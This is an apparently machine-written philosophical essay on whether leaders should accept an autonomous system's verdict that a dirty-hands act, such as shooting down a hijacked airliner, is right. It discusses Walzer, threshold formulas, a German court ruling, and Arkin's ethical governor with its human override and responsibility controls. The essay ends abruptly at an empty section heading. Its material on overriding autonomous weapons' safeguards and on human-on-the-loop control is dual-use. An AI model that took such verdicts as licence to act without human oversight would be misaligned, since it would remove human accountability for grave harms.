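# Should Human Leaders Accept a Robot's Judgement That a Dirty-Hands Decision Is Right?

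## What is a dirty-hands decision, and what would accepting a robot's verdict on one mean?

Philosophers call a leader's decision a dirty-hands decision when it is the best thing to do, all things considered, but still seriously wrongs somebody. The stock example is ordering the torture of one prisoner to save hundreds of people from a bomb. Such a decision differs from ordinary corruption because the leader ought to make it, and it is worse than an unpleasant duty because the person wronged has a real complaint against the leader afterwards.

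The idea goes back at least to Machiavelli, who told rulers they had to learn "how not to be good". The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader with blood on his hands asks whether anyone can govern innocently. The modern debate starts with *Political Action* by the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), who answered that he didn't think he could govern innocently himself. Surveying the literature fifty years later, Christina Nick and Stephen de Wijze observed that both supporters and critics have had to engage with his claims. A newer question is whether a leader should accept an autonomous system's judgement that a dirty-hands act is right. The answer depends on what the system has judged and what accepting its judgement would involve.

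### The ward boss and the bomb

Walzer was joining a debate among moral philosophers about whether a person might face two courses of action and do wrong by taking either. Thomas Nagel had suggested that this could happen. R. B. Brandt thought careful calculation would always show which course was right, and R. M. Hare thought the apparent conflict disappeared at a higher level of moral thinking. Walzer wanted to accept that such conflicts are real without becoming an absolutist, someone who refuses certain acts whatever the consequences. He argued that an act of government can be exactly right in utilitarian terms (judged by its results) and still leave the person who did it guilty of a moral wrong.

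Walzer's milder case is about an election. To win, a principled candidate must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer, that involves granting school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate refuses to discuss it. Walzer finds his reluctance uninteresting if he just feels unclean bargaining with that particular man, but he may have reasons. Some supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that he wants the office more than the cause, or he may simply think the deal dishonest. If the election matters enough, Walzer says, we hope he makes the deal, and we want *him* to make it precisely because he has scruples about it.

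In the other, starker case, a politician wins office on a pledge to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed, and travels to the colonial capital to negotiate. Bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. The authorities hold a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where they are, and somebody must decide whether to authorise torture. The politician orders it, although he believes that torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily during his campaign.

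Walzer thinks such choices arise most sharply in politics, though he doesn't claim they arise only there. Politicians act for other people while also serving themselves, rule over those people, and use violence against them.

### Why the leader has to feel guilty

Walzer thinks the politician who ordered the torture should feel guilty, not just sad. He contrasts him with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who grieves over killing in a just war but doesn't think he has done wrong. The politician believes he has done wrong, and many of the people who voted for him agree. For Walzer, the politician's willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer the public that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it.

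Walzer saw that explaining guilt as just a useful habit, one that makes leaders break fewer rules, undermines itself. Guilt has this effect only if leaders believe they are guilty. A leader who is convinced that he did nothing wrong, and that his guilt merely serves a purpose, has no reason to go on feeling it.

Walzer makes the point with a firing squad. Some squads load a few rifles with blanks and don't tell the men who has them, so no one knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the execution is justified, Walzer has no objection to this trick, which spares innocent men a bad feeling. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway for some overriding reason, Walzer says that finding comfort in the blanks would show his belief was never morally serious. A machine that fires, or recommends firing, might similarly blur a leader's sense of his own part, though Walzer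 did not have machines in mind.

Guilt also slows leaders down, or ought to. They can't be sure that the prisoner will talk or that the deal will bring in the votes. They commit crimes that they "only think ought to be committed", and Walzer doesn't want them to do it too quickly or too often.

Walzer isn't satisfied with private anguish, though, which he finds in Max Weber's picture of the politician as a tragic hero who knowingly does evil and suffers for it ever after. He distrusts such anguish because the politician decides his own punishment. Walzer prefers the model he draws from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose terrorists kill and then accept execution. Without the extremism, the doctrine is that the leader has committed a particular crime and should receive a particular penalty, after which his hands are about as clean as human hands get. Walzer admits that there is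 almost never anyone to impose the penalty. In *Seductions of power*, Hall (2026) is sceptical for a different reason. He asks who the theory's audience is, and doubts the practical guidance it offers to politicians who might take themselves for the admirable kind.

### Excuse, justification and what is left over

Walzer follows the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin in distinguishing two ways to defend an act that looks bad. Someone making an excuse typically admits the act was wrong but says they had no choice, while someone offering a justification typically denies fault. Hamlet does both when he says "I must be cruel only to be kind." He claims that he can't help it ("I must") and that the result will be good ("to be kind"), but he is still being cruel even if the result is good.

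Dirty-hands decisions don't fit neatly under either justification or excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* objects that Walzer tends to conflate the two, since a justified act needs no excuse, and notes that the philosopher Tamar Meisels accepts dirty hands only as grounds for an excuse. The objection has some force, but choosing one category would probably lose the problem. If the torture was simply justified, the leader owes the prisoner nothing. If it was merely excusable, he shouldn't have ordered it, whereas Walzer claims that he should have ordered it and is guilty of it.

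Philosophers call what is left over the *moral remainder*: the wrong, and the guilt or duty of repair, that survives even when the leader picked the best option available. Overridden rules, in Walzer's phrase, "still stand", and he cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may incur a duty to make reparations. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, develops the idea against critics who think no act can be right and wrong at once. A leader can commit what philosophers call a pro tanto wrong, a real wrong that other considerations may outweigh, while doing what is permissible or even required all things considered. The people harmed never waived or forfeited their rights, so the leader may owe them repair. Eggert's point is that "what should I do?" isn't the only moral question in the room. (Some theories deny that any dirt remains.)

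A dirty-hands judgement has two parts, that the act should be done and that it remains a wrong, and a person can grasp one and miss the other. In the bomb case, an absolutist sees the wrong and refuses to act, while a utilitarian who sees no remaining wrong gives the order and feels no guilt.

### How much has to be at stake

The two cases in the 1973 paper differ greatly in scale, and Walzer later set a standard that neither would meet. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that the Allied bombing of German cities, though gravely immoral, was defensible early in the Second World War because Britain faced a "supreme emergency", a danger both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thought the bombing was simply immoral once the prospect of a Nazi victory had receded, and he said the same of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2004 he wrote that dirty hands aren't permissible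 when anything less than "the ongoingness of the community" is at stake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia rightly calls this a dramatic shift. The ward boss case no longer qualifies, and neither does the bomb case, since a city can survive the loss of some hundreds of people. The Encyclopedia also criticizes the new test because Walzer shifts between the survival of a community's members and the survival of their way of life. A people under foreign occupation may lose much of its way of life and still cope, even flourish a little, and it is far from obvious that preventing that loss would justify slaughtering innocents.

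But the 1973 version has remained influential, and Walzer himself returned to its key ideas in *Dirty Hands Revisited* (2023). The choice between the two versions matters for machine verdicts because supreme emergencies are so rare that there would be hardly any past cases to check the verdicts against. If backroom deals also count, a government could be asking for verdicts every week.

### Kamiar's question

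Arash Kamiar brought robots into the dirty-hands problem in 2014 in *Bionic Hands*, an essay for the website Metro Jacksonville. He wrote about lethal autonomous robots, weapons that choose their targets and decide to kill without human review. He borrowed a scale from a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic. A robot with a human *in* the loop strikes only on a commander's instruction. A robot with a human *on* the loop selects targets and strikes by itself, but a person watches and can override it. A robot with humans *out* of the loop acts without any human involvement.

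Kamiar took seriously the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin proposed fitting robot weapons with an "ethical governor" that would hold them to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He argued that robots without fear, anger or a wish for revenge could behave more humanely than people. If he succeeds, the robot becomes the ethicist as well as the strategist. Kamiar then asks, if the robot deems a dirty-hands decision right, "why should a human think any differently?"

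Kamiar compares the robot to a pocket calculator. People balance their bank accounts on the cheapest model without ever testing its algorithms, and are surprised when it goes wrong. More complicated machines get more care, and airliners are tested often and rigorously, but people come to trust those too. If engineers can build a machine that makes moral decisions as a principled human would, perhaps it will earn the same trust. He imagines leaders asking themselves "WWAID?", short for "what would artificial intelligence do?"

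The comparison with a calculator is right that trust doesn't require understanding. Passengers trust an aircraft's software, though hardly any of them could follow the tests on it. Whether moral verdicts can build up a record like a calculator's depends on the evidence and on whether moral questions have right answers. But even a perfectly reliable robot would differ from a calculator. Once a calculator shows that 17 times 23 is 391, the user has no further fact about the calculation to face up to. A verdict of "right" on a dirty-hands decision covers only whether to do it. A leader who completely agreed with a flawless machine about the act would still have to recognise that she had wronged people by doing it. Programmers could include that in the system's output, which would make the verdict more accurate, but she would still have to take on the guilt and make amends.

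Kamiar worries most that leaders would stop struggling with these decisions. Walzer's good politician has to wrestle with the decision and know that he is responsible for it. Leaders who hand the decision to robots may avoid both, and Kamiar suspects that some would do so deliberately. He then asks who has the dirty hands, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer, the politician or the robot, and leaves open whether the public would be better off with dirty-handed leaders or with leaders who have avoided the problem.

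Here he relies on Walzer, whom he quotes as saying that anguish is the only acceptable excuse for political crimes and that nobody wants rulers who have lost their souls. In the original, these are separate sentences a page apart, and the one about anguish describes the Weberian tradition that Walzer goes on to criticise. The misquotation changes what a robot would be taking away. If Walzer required only anguish, a leader could meet the requirement by agonising over the robot's recommendation before following it. Walzer requires the leader to admit a specific wrong and face a penalty that the leader doesn't set alone.

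Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, applies Walzer's demand to military command, arguing that the burden of the moral remainder must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Filler adds, as Kamiar's essay does not, that a commander may also dirty her hands by refusing the machine, if she knowingly keeps to a slower or less discriminating human process when a tightly constrained system could reasonably have spared civilians.

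### An airliner and a stadium

Suppose a hijacked airliner with 160 people aboard may be heading for a stadium, where a crash would kill 3,000 people. The head of government has to decide whether to have the plane shot down. An autonomous system, which is software with no body or weapon, tells her that shooting it down is right.

Governments have faced such decisions. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Eggert recalls, President Bush ordered the shooting down of any further planes suspected of being hijacked. Germany passed a law to allow such an order, but its Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006. Crooked Timber's *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (2011) describes the Kantian reasoning behind the ruling, which was that attacking the plane would fail to respect the passengers' dignity, even if they were going to die within minutes anyway. The blogger thought this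 close to a reductio ad absurdum of the Kantian view. *Hijacked Airplanes*, an article that starts from the same ruling, concludes that a private person who brought the plane down would commit a criminal wrong but deserve an excuse, whereas state officials could legitimately save the greater number. Austin's distinction may therefore apply differently to private people and state officials.

On Walzer's 1973 account, the airliner is a dirty-hands case if shooting it down is right, because the passengers have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. On his 2004 account it isn't one, because 3,000 deaths would be a catastrophe but not the end of a community. The word "may" means that the leader has to act without knowing where the plane is going, just as "probably" marked uncertainty in the story of the captured rebel.

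If she accepts the system's verdict, that could mean *believing* that shooting the plane down is right, *acting* on the verdict by giving the order, or *treating it as an excuse* by telling the passengers' families, or herself, that it takes the blame away. She could do one of these without another. She might believe the verdict and still not give the order, because her country's highest court has forbidden it. She might give the order while doubting the verdict, because she has no time to think the matter through and thinks the system is right more often than she is. Or she might believe it, act on it, and then tell the families that she had their relatives killed and is responsible for it.

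Kamiar's question about what a human should *think* is about belief, while his worry about leaders escaping the struggle is mostly about excuse. A very reliable machine would give a leader a strong reason to believe its verdict, and probably to act on it, but it wouldn't follow that she may use it to deflect blame. She could try to do so in two ways. "The system said it was right, so I did nothing wrong" is a justification in Austin's sense, and it is false if this is a dirty-hands case. "I did wrong, but I relied on the system" is an excuse in the strict sense, and we would need a further argument to establish whether it is a good one.

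All this assumes a system that advises. If an air-defence system identified the plane and fired by itself, the head of government would have no verdict to accept on the day. She would have made her decision earlier, when she approved the system and the conditions under which it fires, knowing nothing about this flight or the people on it. *The Different Sources of Dirty Hands* (2025) distinguishes dirty episodes, which are single, separable decisions, from dirty rules and dirty careers. The paper is about politicians, but the distinction applies fairly well here. A leader with an adviser faces an episode, while a leader who deploys a machine that acts has adopted something closer to a rule. A system with a human on the loop falls in between, since it fires unless she stops it and she can therefore bring the plane down by not intervening.

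## Is there a right answer for a robot to find?

A machine can be reliable about dirty-hands decisions only if some verdicts on them are correct. Philosophers disagree about which verdicts are correct, and they disagree about more than whether to shoot the airliner down. Depending on the theory, the correct output might be "do it", "never do it", "do it, and you will have wronged these people" or "it's wrong, but do it anyway". In some cases there may be no correct output. Anyone testing a system's verdicts would first have to choose a theory to judge them by.

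### Choosing the lesser evil

A machine would have the simplest job if Kai Nielsen were right. In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, Nielsen (2007) argued that politicians who take horrible measures to avoid even worse evils are not guilty of moral crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a leader in this position should always choose the lesser of two evils. She will probably feel guilty, but that doesn't mean she is guilty. Nielsen called himself a "weak consequentialist" and not a utilitarian, though in these cases both views lead to much the same choice.

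On this view, there is a right answer, except in ties. If shooting down the plane is the lesser evil, the correct verdict is "shoot". A system would be mistaken to add that the leader would be wronging the passengers.

Eggert objects that the lesser evil is still an evil done to someone. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one man instead of five. Her only justification is that this saves the five, which gives us no reason to think the one man has lost his right not to be killed.

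Some philosophers reply by defining the right more narrowly. They say the man only ever had a right not to be killed without justification, so the bystander hasn't infringed it. Eggert thinks this reasoning is in the wrong order, because we would have to know whether killing him was justified before we could say what rights he had. A machine built on this model couldn't use rights to reach its verdict, because it would need the verdict to work out what the rights were.

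Nielsen doesn't need the narrow definition, since a consequentialist can do without rights at this level. But he has to accept the implausible claim that the leader owes the passengers' families nothing for having wronged them, even if paying them would be good policy.

### Acts that no result can justify

Absolutists think it is a mistake even to start the comparison. Nagel (1972) defended a qualified version of their view in *War and Massacre*, during the Vietnam War. The forbidden acts include murder, which Nagel defined as the deliberate killing of the harmless. Absolutists can still try to do as much good as they can without murdering anyone. If shooting down the plane is murder, they would say that any verdict permitting it is mistaken, however good the evidence about where the plane is going.

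Nagel's absolutist must never commit murder, even to prevent other murders. A system following this rule would have to discard murder as an option before it started calculating. If an engineer instead told the system to treat murder as the worst thing in the world and minimise it, the system would commit one murder to prevent several.

But shooting down the plane may not be murder. Catholic theologians distinguish killing someone deliberately, as an end or a means, from causing a death as a foreseen side effect, which their doctrine of double effect sometimes permits. The passengers' deaths do nothing to save the stadium, since the leader would have to shoot down the plane even if it were empty, so a defender of the doctrine might call them a side effect.

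Nagel considers a similar defence, in which an air force bombs a village of a hundred people because about twenty of them are guerrillas, then says it was attacking the area where the guerrillas were. He thinks the law of double effect is too easy to manipulate in this way, and prefers the plainer distinction between what we do to people and what merely happens to them as a result. On that distinction, killing the villagers is something the bombers do to them, and the same is presumably true of firing a missile at a plane with people on it. So two absolutists with identical information could disagree about the airliner, and someone would have to tell a machine how to describe the act.

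Critics often accuse absolutists of keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. Nagel answers that murder can only dirty someone's hands if it is already wrong, so the wish to keep them clean can't be the reason for prohibiting it. That seems right, but it doesn't help the 3,000 people in the stadium. Walzer complains that absolutists refuse to think about what it would mean for the heavens to fall.

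The Stanford Encyclopedia points out in reply that everyone is an absolutist about something. Utilitarians allow no exceptions to the rule that we should bring about the best results, and we are probably surer that murder is wrong than we are of that rule. Absolutists also distrust the examples. The philosopher Henry Shue once accepted that torture might be permissible in extreme cases, but later decided that ticking-bomb stories belonged to "dreamland".

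These replies show that absolutism is worth taking seriously, but not that it is right about extreme cases. Even Nagel thought that keeping to a prohibition may become impossible when the case for breaking it is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", though he added that the act still "does not become all right".

### Right and wrong together

That last remark places the conflict within morality, as Walzer did in 1973. Nagel tries to explain the conflict by asking what we could say to the victim. We can tell someone we are leaving behind in a fire that we have to save the others, but we can't tell a prisoner, while pulling out his fingernails, that he must understand how badly we need his confederates' names. A utilitarian would say it anyway and expect a reasonable prisoner to see the point. Nagel thinks this justification is really addressed to the world at large. He associates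 utilitarianism with a "benevolent bureaucrat" whose justifications are administrative.

A machine's calculation about the airliner would be administrative in this sense. A passenger could check every step, find no error and still have a complaint.

If Eggert's answer to the charge of contradiction works, as it seems to, the correct verdict is "shoot, and you will have wronged the passengers".

But this assumes that one option is better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this point to distinguish dirty hands from true moral dilemmas. In a dilemma, the moral objections to both options are equally strong and neither is justified, whereas a dirty-hands theorist always thinks one of them is necessary. Eggert defines dirty hands less strictly, as a conflict between two duties where neither naturally outweighs the other. Nagel doubted that such conflicts could always be resolved. If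 he was right, a system that has to answer either "shoot" or "don't shoot" will sometimes be wrong whichever it picks. A better system could report that neither option is justified, but a leader might find it hard to distinguish that from a report that the system is uncertain.

Walzer's later work suggests breaking the tie in favour of the duties of the role, because political leaders are there to protect the community. The Encyclopedia objects that in other roles, the general duty to protect life can override the role's own duties in an emergency. When a client told a counsellor at Berkeley that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend, the counsellor broke confidentiality and told the police, who investigated but took no further action. After the client killed her, a court held that the counsellor should also have warned her or her family. Defenders of Walzer have to say that politics is an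 exception, and it isn't clear why it should be.

### When necessity overrides morality

Perhaps the conflict is between morality and necessity, rather than within morality. Most moral theorists think that morality is both *comprehensive*, meaning relevant to every decision, and *dominant*, meaning that it overrides every other kind of reason. Someone could accept that morality is comprehensive but deny that it's dominant. On this view, necessity would override morality in an extreme emergency.

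On this view, shooting down the plane is morally wrong, but the leader should do it anyway. A machine that called the act morally right would be mistaken, even though its advice was good. If it called the act wrong, it would be correct, but the leader would still need to know whether necessity applied, and a purely moral adviser couldn't tell her that.

A leader facing this kind of necessity still has a choice, since the British government could have refused to bomb German cities. Thomas Hobbes offered one account of the necessity, arguing that moral rules exist to preserve us and so don't bind us to act on them when that would mean certain ruin. The Encyclopedia calls this plausible for promises in a world where nobody keeps them, but much less so for other parts of morality. It cites Hanna Levy-Haas, who argued in the Belsen concentration camp with a professor who thought that the need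 to survive had replaced morality there. She replied that he was asking her to betray her principles to save her skin, and for someone like her, ruin includes losing one's integrity.

A defender of necessity could answer that the head of government is trying to save 3,000 other people, not herself. But that sounds like a moral reason, and if it is one, the conflict is within morality after all.

### The threshold and the number k

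Many philosophers settle on threshold deontology, the view that a moral prohibition holds until the harm of obeying it passes some high level. It prohibits killing in ordinary cases but permits it when needed to prevent a catastrophe, and it looks like something a machine could compute.

A simplified version for the airliner would be to shoot only if

p × 3,000 ≥ k × 160

where p is the chance that the plane is going to hit the stadium, and k is how much more weight killing a person carries than failing to save one. The rule assumes that a missile would certainly save everyone in the stadium and that nobody would die from falling wreckage. At p = 0.4, the expected number of people saved is 1,200. If k is 1, the rule permits shooting, because 1,200 is more than 160. If k is 10, the rule forbids it, because 1,200 is less than 1,600.

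| k | k × 160 | Lowest p that permits shooting | Verdict at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.05 | permitted |
| 5 | 800 | 0.27 | permitted |
| 10 | 1,600 | 0.53 | forbidden |
| 20 | 3,200 | none | forbidden |
| 50 | 8,000 | none | forbidden |

Better data can change p. An intercepted phone call might raise it from 0.4 to 0.6, which at k = 10 would reverse the verdict, since 1,800 is more than 1,600. But the system cannot learn k from the call or the radar. If k is above 18.75, the rule forbids shooting even when the attack is certain. Two systems with the same facts about the plane but different values of k could therefore give opposite verdicts without either malfunctioning.

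Critics doubt that anyone can set such a number without making it up. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) discusses a version of this objection from Anthony Ellis. In this version, terrorists threaten to blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless we murder someone. If it's wrong to murder one person to save one, but right to murder one to save 400, at what number does it become right? Ellis argues that any answer will be arbitrary, because the wrongness of killing doesn't depend on results, the case for killing depends entirely on them, and there is no common scale for weighing the two. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) takes up a similar worry from Larry Alexander, who thinks that deontologists add thresholds just to escape counterexamples.

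Cook replies that the threshold is a range, not a point. In Ellis's case, murder might be forbidden when it would save fewer than 50 people, permitted but not required between 50 and 100, and required above that. We find the range by consulting common moral intuitions, which are firm at either end and uncertain in the middle.

If Cook is right, a machine could look for k by surveying people. But a survey only measures how much weight people think killing has. It shows how much weight killing actually has only if the public's intuitions settle the matter, and no survey can establish that they do. In real systems, such weights come from designers or training data, and neither source makes them correct.

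The size of k also matters a great deal. Cook cites Nagel's remark that the prohibition on killing an innocent person might give way at, say, fifty deaths, and takes this to imply a ratio of about 50 to 1. Shooting down the airliner falls far short of that ratio, because it would save fewer than nineteen people for each person killed even if the attack were certain.

Raising k can't fix a second problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that once the scales favour an act, a threshold theorist has no reason to say that any wrong remains. A high k makes permission rarer, but a leader who gets it is still free of guilt, as on Nielsen's view. Cook insists that the theory stays deontological beyond the threshold, which may leave room for a moral remainder, but the inequality doesn't contain one, so a programmer would have to add it.

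### What the German court refused to weigh

The German law on hijacked planes called for a judgement of this kind. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order a plane shot down only if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Six people brought a constitutional complaint because they often flew, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* upheld their complaint for two reasons.

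The technical reason was that the constitution didn't allow the federal government to use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was the right to life together with human dignity. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects if it killed them as a means to save others. Its duty to protect people on the ground didn't change this, because the state may protect them only by constitutional means.

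Some of the reasoning is about p. A pilots' association told the judges that fighter pilots can't get close enough to see much, and that people could generally only guess at the hijackers' motives until the end. The judgment also describes a 2003 incident in which an armed man in a hijacked aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands.

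A better machine might address this part of the ruling but not the rest, because the judges didn't think certainty would give the state a right to kill the passengers.

The Federal Constitutional Court also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, holding that people with minutes to live have the same protection as anyone else. The rule above likewise counts all 160 passengers in full. But if the plane is going to hit the stadium, they will die whatever the leader does. Someone who counted only the deaths that shooting would *add* would replace 160 with (1 − p) × 160, which is 96 at p = 0.4. With k = 10, the right-hand side falls from 1,600 to 960, and the rule then permits shooting. As p approaches 1, it permits shooting at any value of k. So even a machine with the correct p and k could get the answer wrong if it was wrong about whether people with minutes to live count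 in full.

The judges accepted some weighing. They concluded that the state could shoot down a plane carrying only attackers after asking whether the measure was proportionate. They left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself, which is close to the only case in which Walzer's later view allows dirty hands. They also left open how the criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. This doesn't prove that the judges were right about morality, but it does mean that reasonable people disagree about whether there should be a k at all, as well as about its value.

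### Right for the machine, wrong for the leader

All these theories are about what a person should do. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, ask how we should program machines that act without direct human control. They argue that we may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human. They therefore reject the natural answer, which they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, that we may program a machine to do something in a given situation if, and only if, an impartial human could permissibly do it there.

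One reason is that people can find out in advance how a robot is programmed. Imagine that a police force replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to every kidnapping with lethal force, killing the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If everyone knows this, there will probably be no kidnappings, so programming the robots this way may well be permissible. But if someone took hostages anyway, it would seem wrong for a human operator to order such an attack.

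The other reason is that programmers often don't know who will be harmed. Suppose three unconscious patients have a disease that will take one of three forms, all equally likely. Each form is harmless to a different patient, because of blood type, and fatal to the other two. A drug reverses this, killing the patient who would have survived and curing the others. Once doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing an identified healthy person to save two, and most people, though not utilitarians, would balk at that. But if the doctors have to program a medical robot before the disease develops, programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Francis and Karhu think this is permissible.

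One objection is that the programmers know they will be killing somebody, whoever it turns out to be. Francis and Karhu answer by splitting the drug into three, one for each patient. Giving Ali his drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so it's permissible, just as a risky operation would be. The same goes for the other two patients. If giving each drug is permissible, so is giving all three, which has exactly the same effect as giving the original drug.

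The philosopher Johann Frick would object that we can't escape the need to justify a killing by having a machine do it later. He thinks each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at the time, including stages a machine carries out. Francis and Karhu reply that a machine isn't a moral agent, so when it acts, nobody is doing anything that needs justifying. People need to justify only their decisions to program and deploy it.

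Their arguments extend fairly naturally to airliners, which they don't discuss. Hijackers might not bother if they knew that an automatic system would shoot them down. Suppose also that, before anyone boards, you have an equal chance of being any of the 3,160 people involved. If p is 0.4, your risk of dying is 40 per cent without the system and about 5 per cent with it. That is a strong reason to want the system, but the leader can't offer it to the passengers on the day, when everyone knows who is on the plane.

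The German judges came close to the opposite conclusion. Francis and Karhu are more lenient about the rule than about the act, while the judges struck down a general law and left undecided whether someone who acted without it would be criminally liable. The judges also dismissed the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down as "an entirely preposterous fiction". This doesn't refute Francis and Karhu, who rely on people's interests and not on their consent.

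If Francis and Karhu are right, an act can be right for the machine without being right for the leader. "Shooting is right" could mean that it was right to program a system to shoot in situations like this one, or that it would be right for the head of government to give the order now. She needs to know whether she should give the order. If the government built its adviser from the software of an automatic air-defence system, she might get an answer about the programming instead, without realising it.

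It also matters whether she can stop the machine. If programming it to shoot was right, but shooting would be wrong for a human, it seems she should approve the program and then override it, which makes no sense. Francis and Karhu mainly respond by limiting their claim to machines that nobody can interfere with. A system with a human on the loop doesn't qualify, so the leader would have no licence to program it to do anything she couldn't rightly order herself.

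They also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be permissible to leave the machine alone, just as we should stick to the result of a fair lottery even if we would otherwise have shared things out equally. On that view, she could let the system fire even though it would have been wrong for her to give the order. The lottery comparison is weaker for the airliner because the hijackers chose the plane.

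## How does a machine reach a moral verdict, and how reliable is it?

Kamiar asked about a robot that judges a dirty-hands decision to be right. He had in mind Ronald Arkin's robots, which couldn't make that judgement. Arkin designed them to obey the laws of war without exception, and left any decision to break those laws to people. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, may well call such a decision right if someone asks. The two designs work and fail very differently.

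### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the ethical governor as a bolt-on component between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

Suppose the robot's control software proposes bombing a group of soldiers. The governor turns data from sensors and intelligence reports into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and checks them against two lists. The first contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's instructions on when to use force), and the strike must not break any of them. The second contains obligations from the rules of engagement, and at least one must require the strike, not just permit it. If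 the proposal passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It blocks the strike if the proposal fails either check or if it finds no acceptable combination. If the strike would break a prohibition, the governor also reports which one to the human commander.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The team had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so the software ordered a strike. The governor blocked the strike because cemeteries were on the list of protected sites. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would damage either building, found one that spared both, and permitted the attack, although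 the attack might kill the people in the taxi.

That output was only a permission. The calculation included the people in the taxi as estimated harm, but once that harm was low enough for a target of that importance, the verdict did not record them. The designers had chosen how much harm each level of importance would justify, using values they called hypothetical, which raises the same problem as choosing k.

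These simulations show that the software can follow its rules, but not that the rules are right or that a robot could apply them in a real war. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that the robot could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, which they admitted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department meant to use the design, Arkin said that was a question for the department.

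### Guilt as a number

Another component, the ethical adaptor, keeps a running total that the designers call guilt. After each strike, the robot compares the damage it caused with the damage it predicted. If the result is worse than predicted by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the total. Leaving out two terms that play no part in the team's worked example, the formula is

guilt added = a × (∞ × F + 1 × N + 50 × E + 25 × S)

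where F is the number of friendly casualties and N the number of noncombatant casualties. E and S measure how far noncombatant casualties and damage to buildings exceeded what the target's importance allowed. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

In the example, a bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building, neither of which the robot had predicted. The mission is of medium importance, so the adaptor adds 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. That exceeds the limit for the largest bombs, and the adaptor disables them. A second strike, with missiles, also does more harm than predicted. This brings the total to its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables all the weapons. The total can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Arkin and colleagues say the weights are arbitrary placeholders and the robot doesn't feel anything.

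The adaptor is a sensible safety device, since a robot whose predictions keep turning out wrong loses its most destructive weapons. But it is almost backwards as a model of dirty hands, because the team meant it for *unintended* harm, and Walzer's politician is guilty partly because he knew what he was ordering. If a robot predicted that shooting down the airliner would kill 160 people, and it did kill 160, the adaptor would add no guilt unless a human criticised the robot, because the prediction was correct.

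The factor a also conflicts with Walzer's view that necessity can be a reason to do the act but doesn't reduce the guilt. The strike in the example would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance.

### Leaving the override to people

Arkin's design does address dirty hands, in a component called the responsibility advisor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, take from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* the idea that someone might override the laws of war when facing an "imminent catastrophe". They quote his remark that the rights still stand when a statesman overrides them, and that the statesman must bear the guilt. They conclude that a robot should always obey the laws of war, and that only humans should be able to override them.

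Before a mission, the advisor takes the operator through five steps:

1. It checks who the operator is and when they last had training.
2. The operator chooses a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The operator reads and accepts each obligation to use force, with related past cases.
4. The operator accepts any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility, and the advisor releases the mission.

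During the mission, people can make the robot fire when the governor has blocked the shot. This takes two people with separate codes, and the operator has to read and tick off every rule the shot would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop the robot from firing without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against letting people override the governor to make the robot fire, and suggest it might be wise to leave that option out altogether.

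This is the closest the architecture comes to expressing "right, but still a wrong". The machine lists the rules that the act would break, and the people who override it have to judge for themselves that the act is right anyway. If a system like this were monitoring the airliner, and its rules protected the passengers, it would classify shooting as forbidden, and the head of government would have to decide whether the emergency was grave enough to shoot anyway. Walzer might well approve, but she would have no verdict in favour of shooting to accept. The test of the advisor was also very limited. An experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the system displayed the relevant rules.

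### How a language model produces a moral answer

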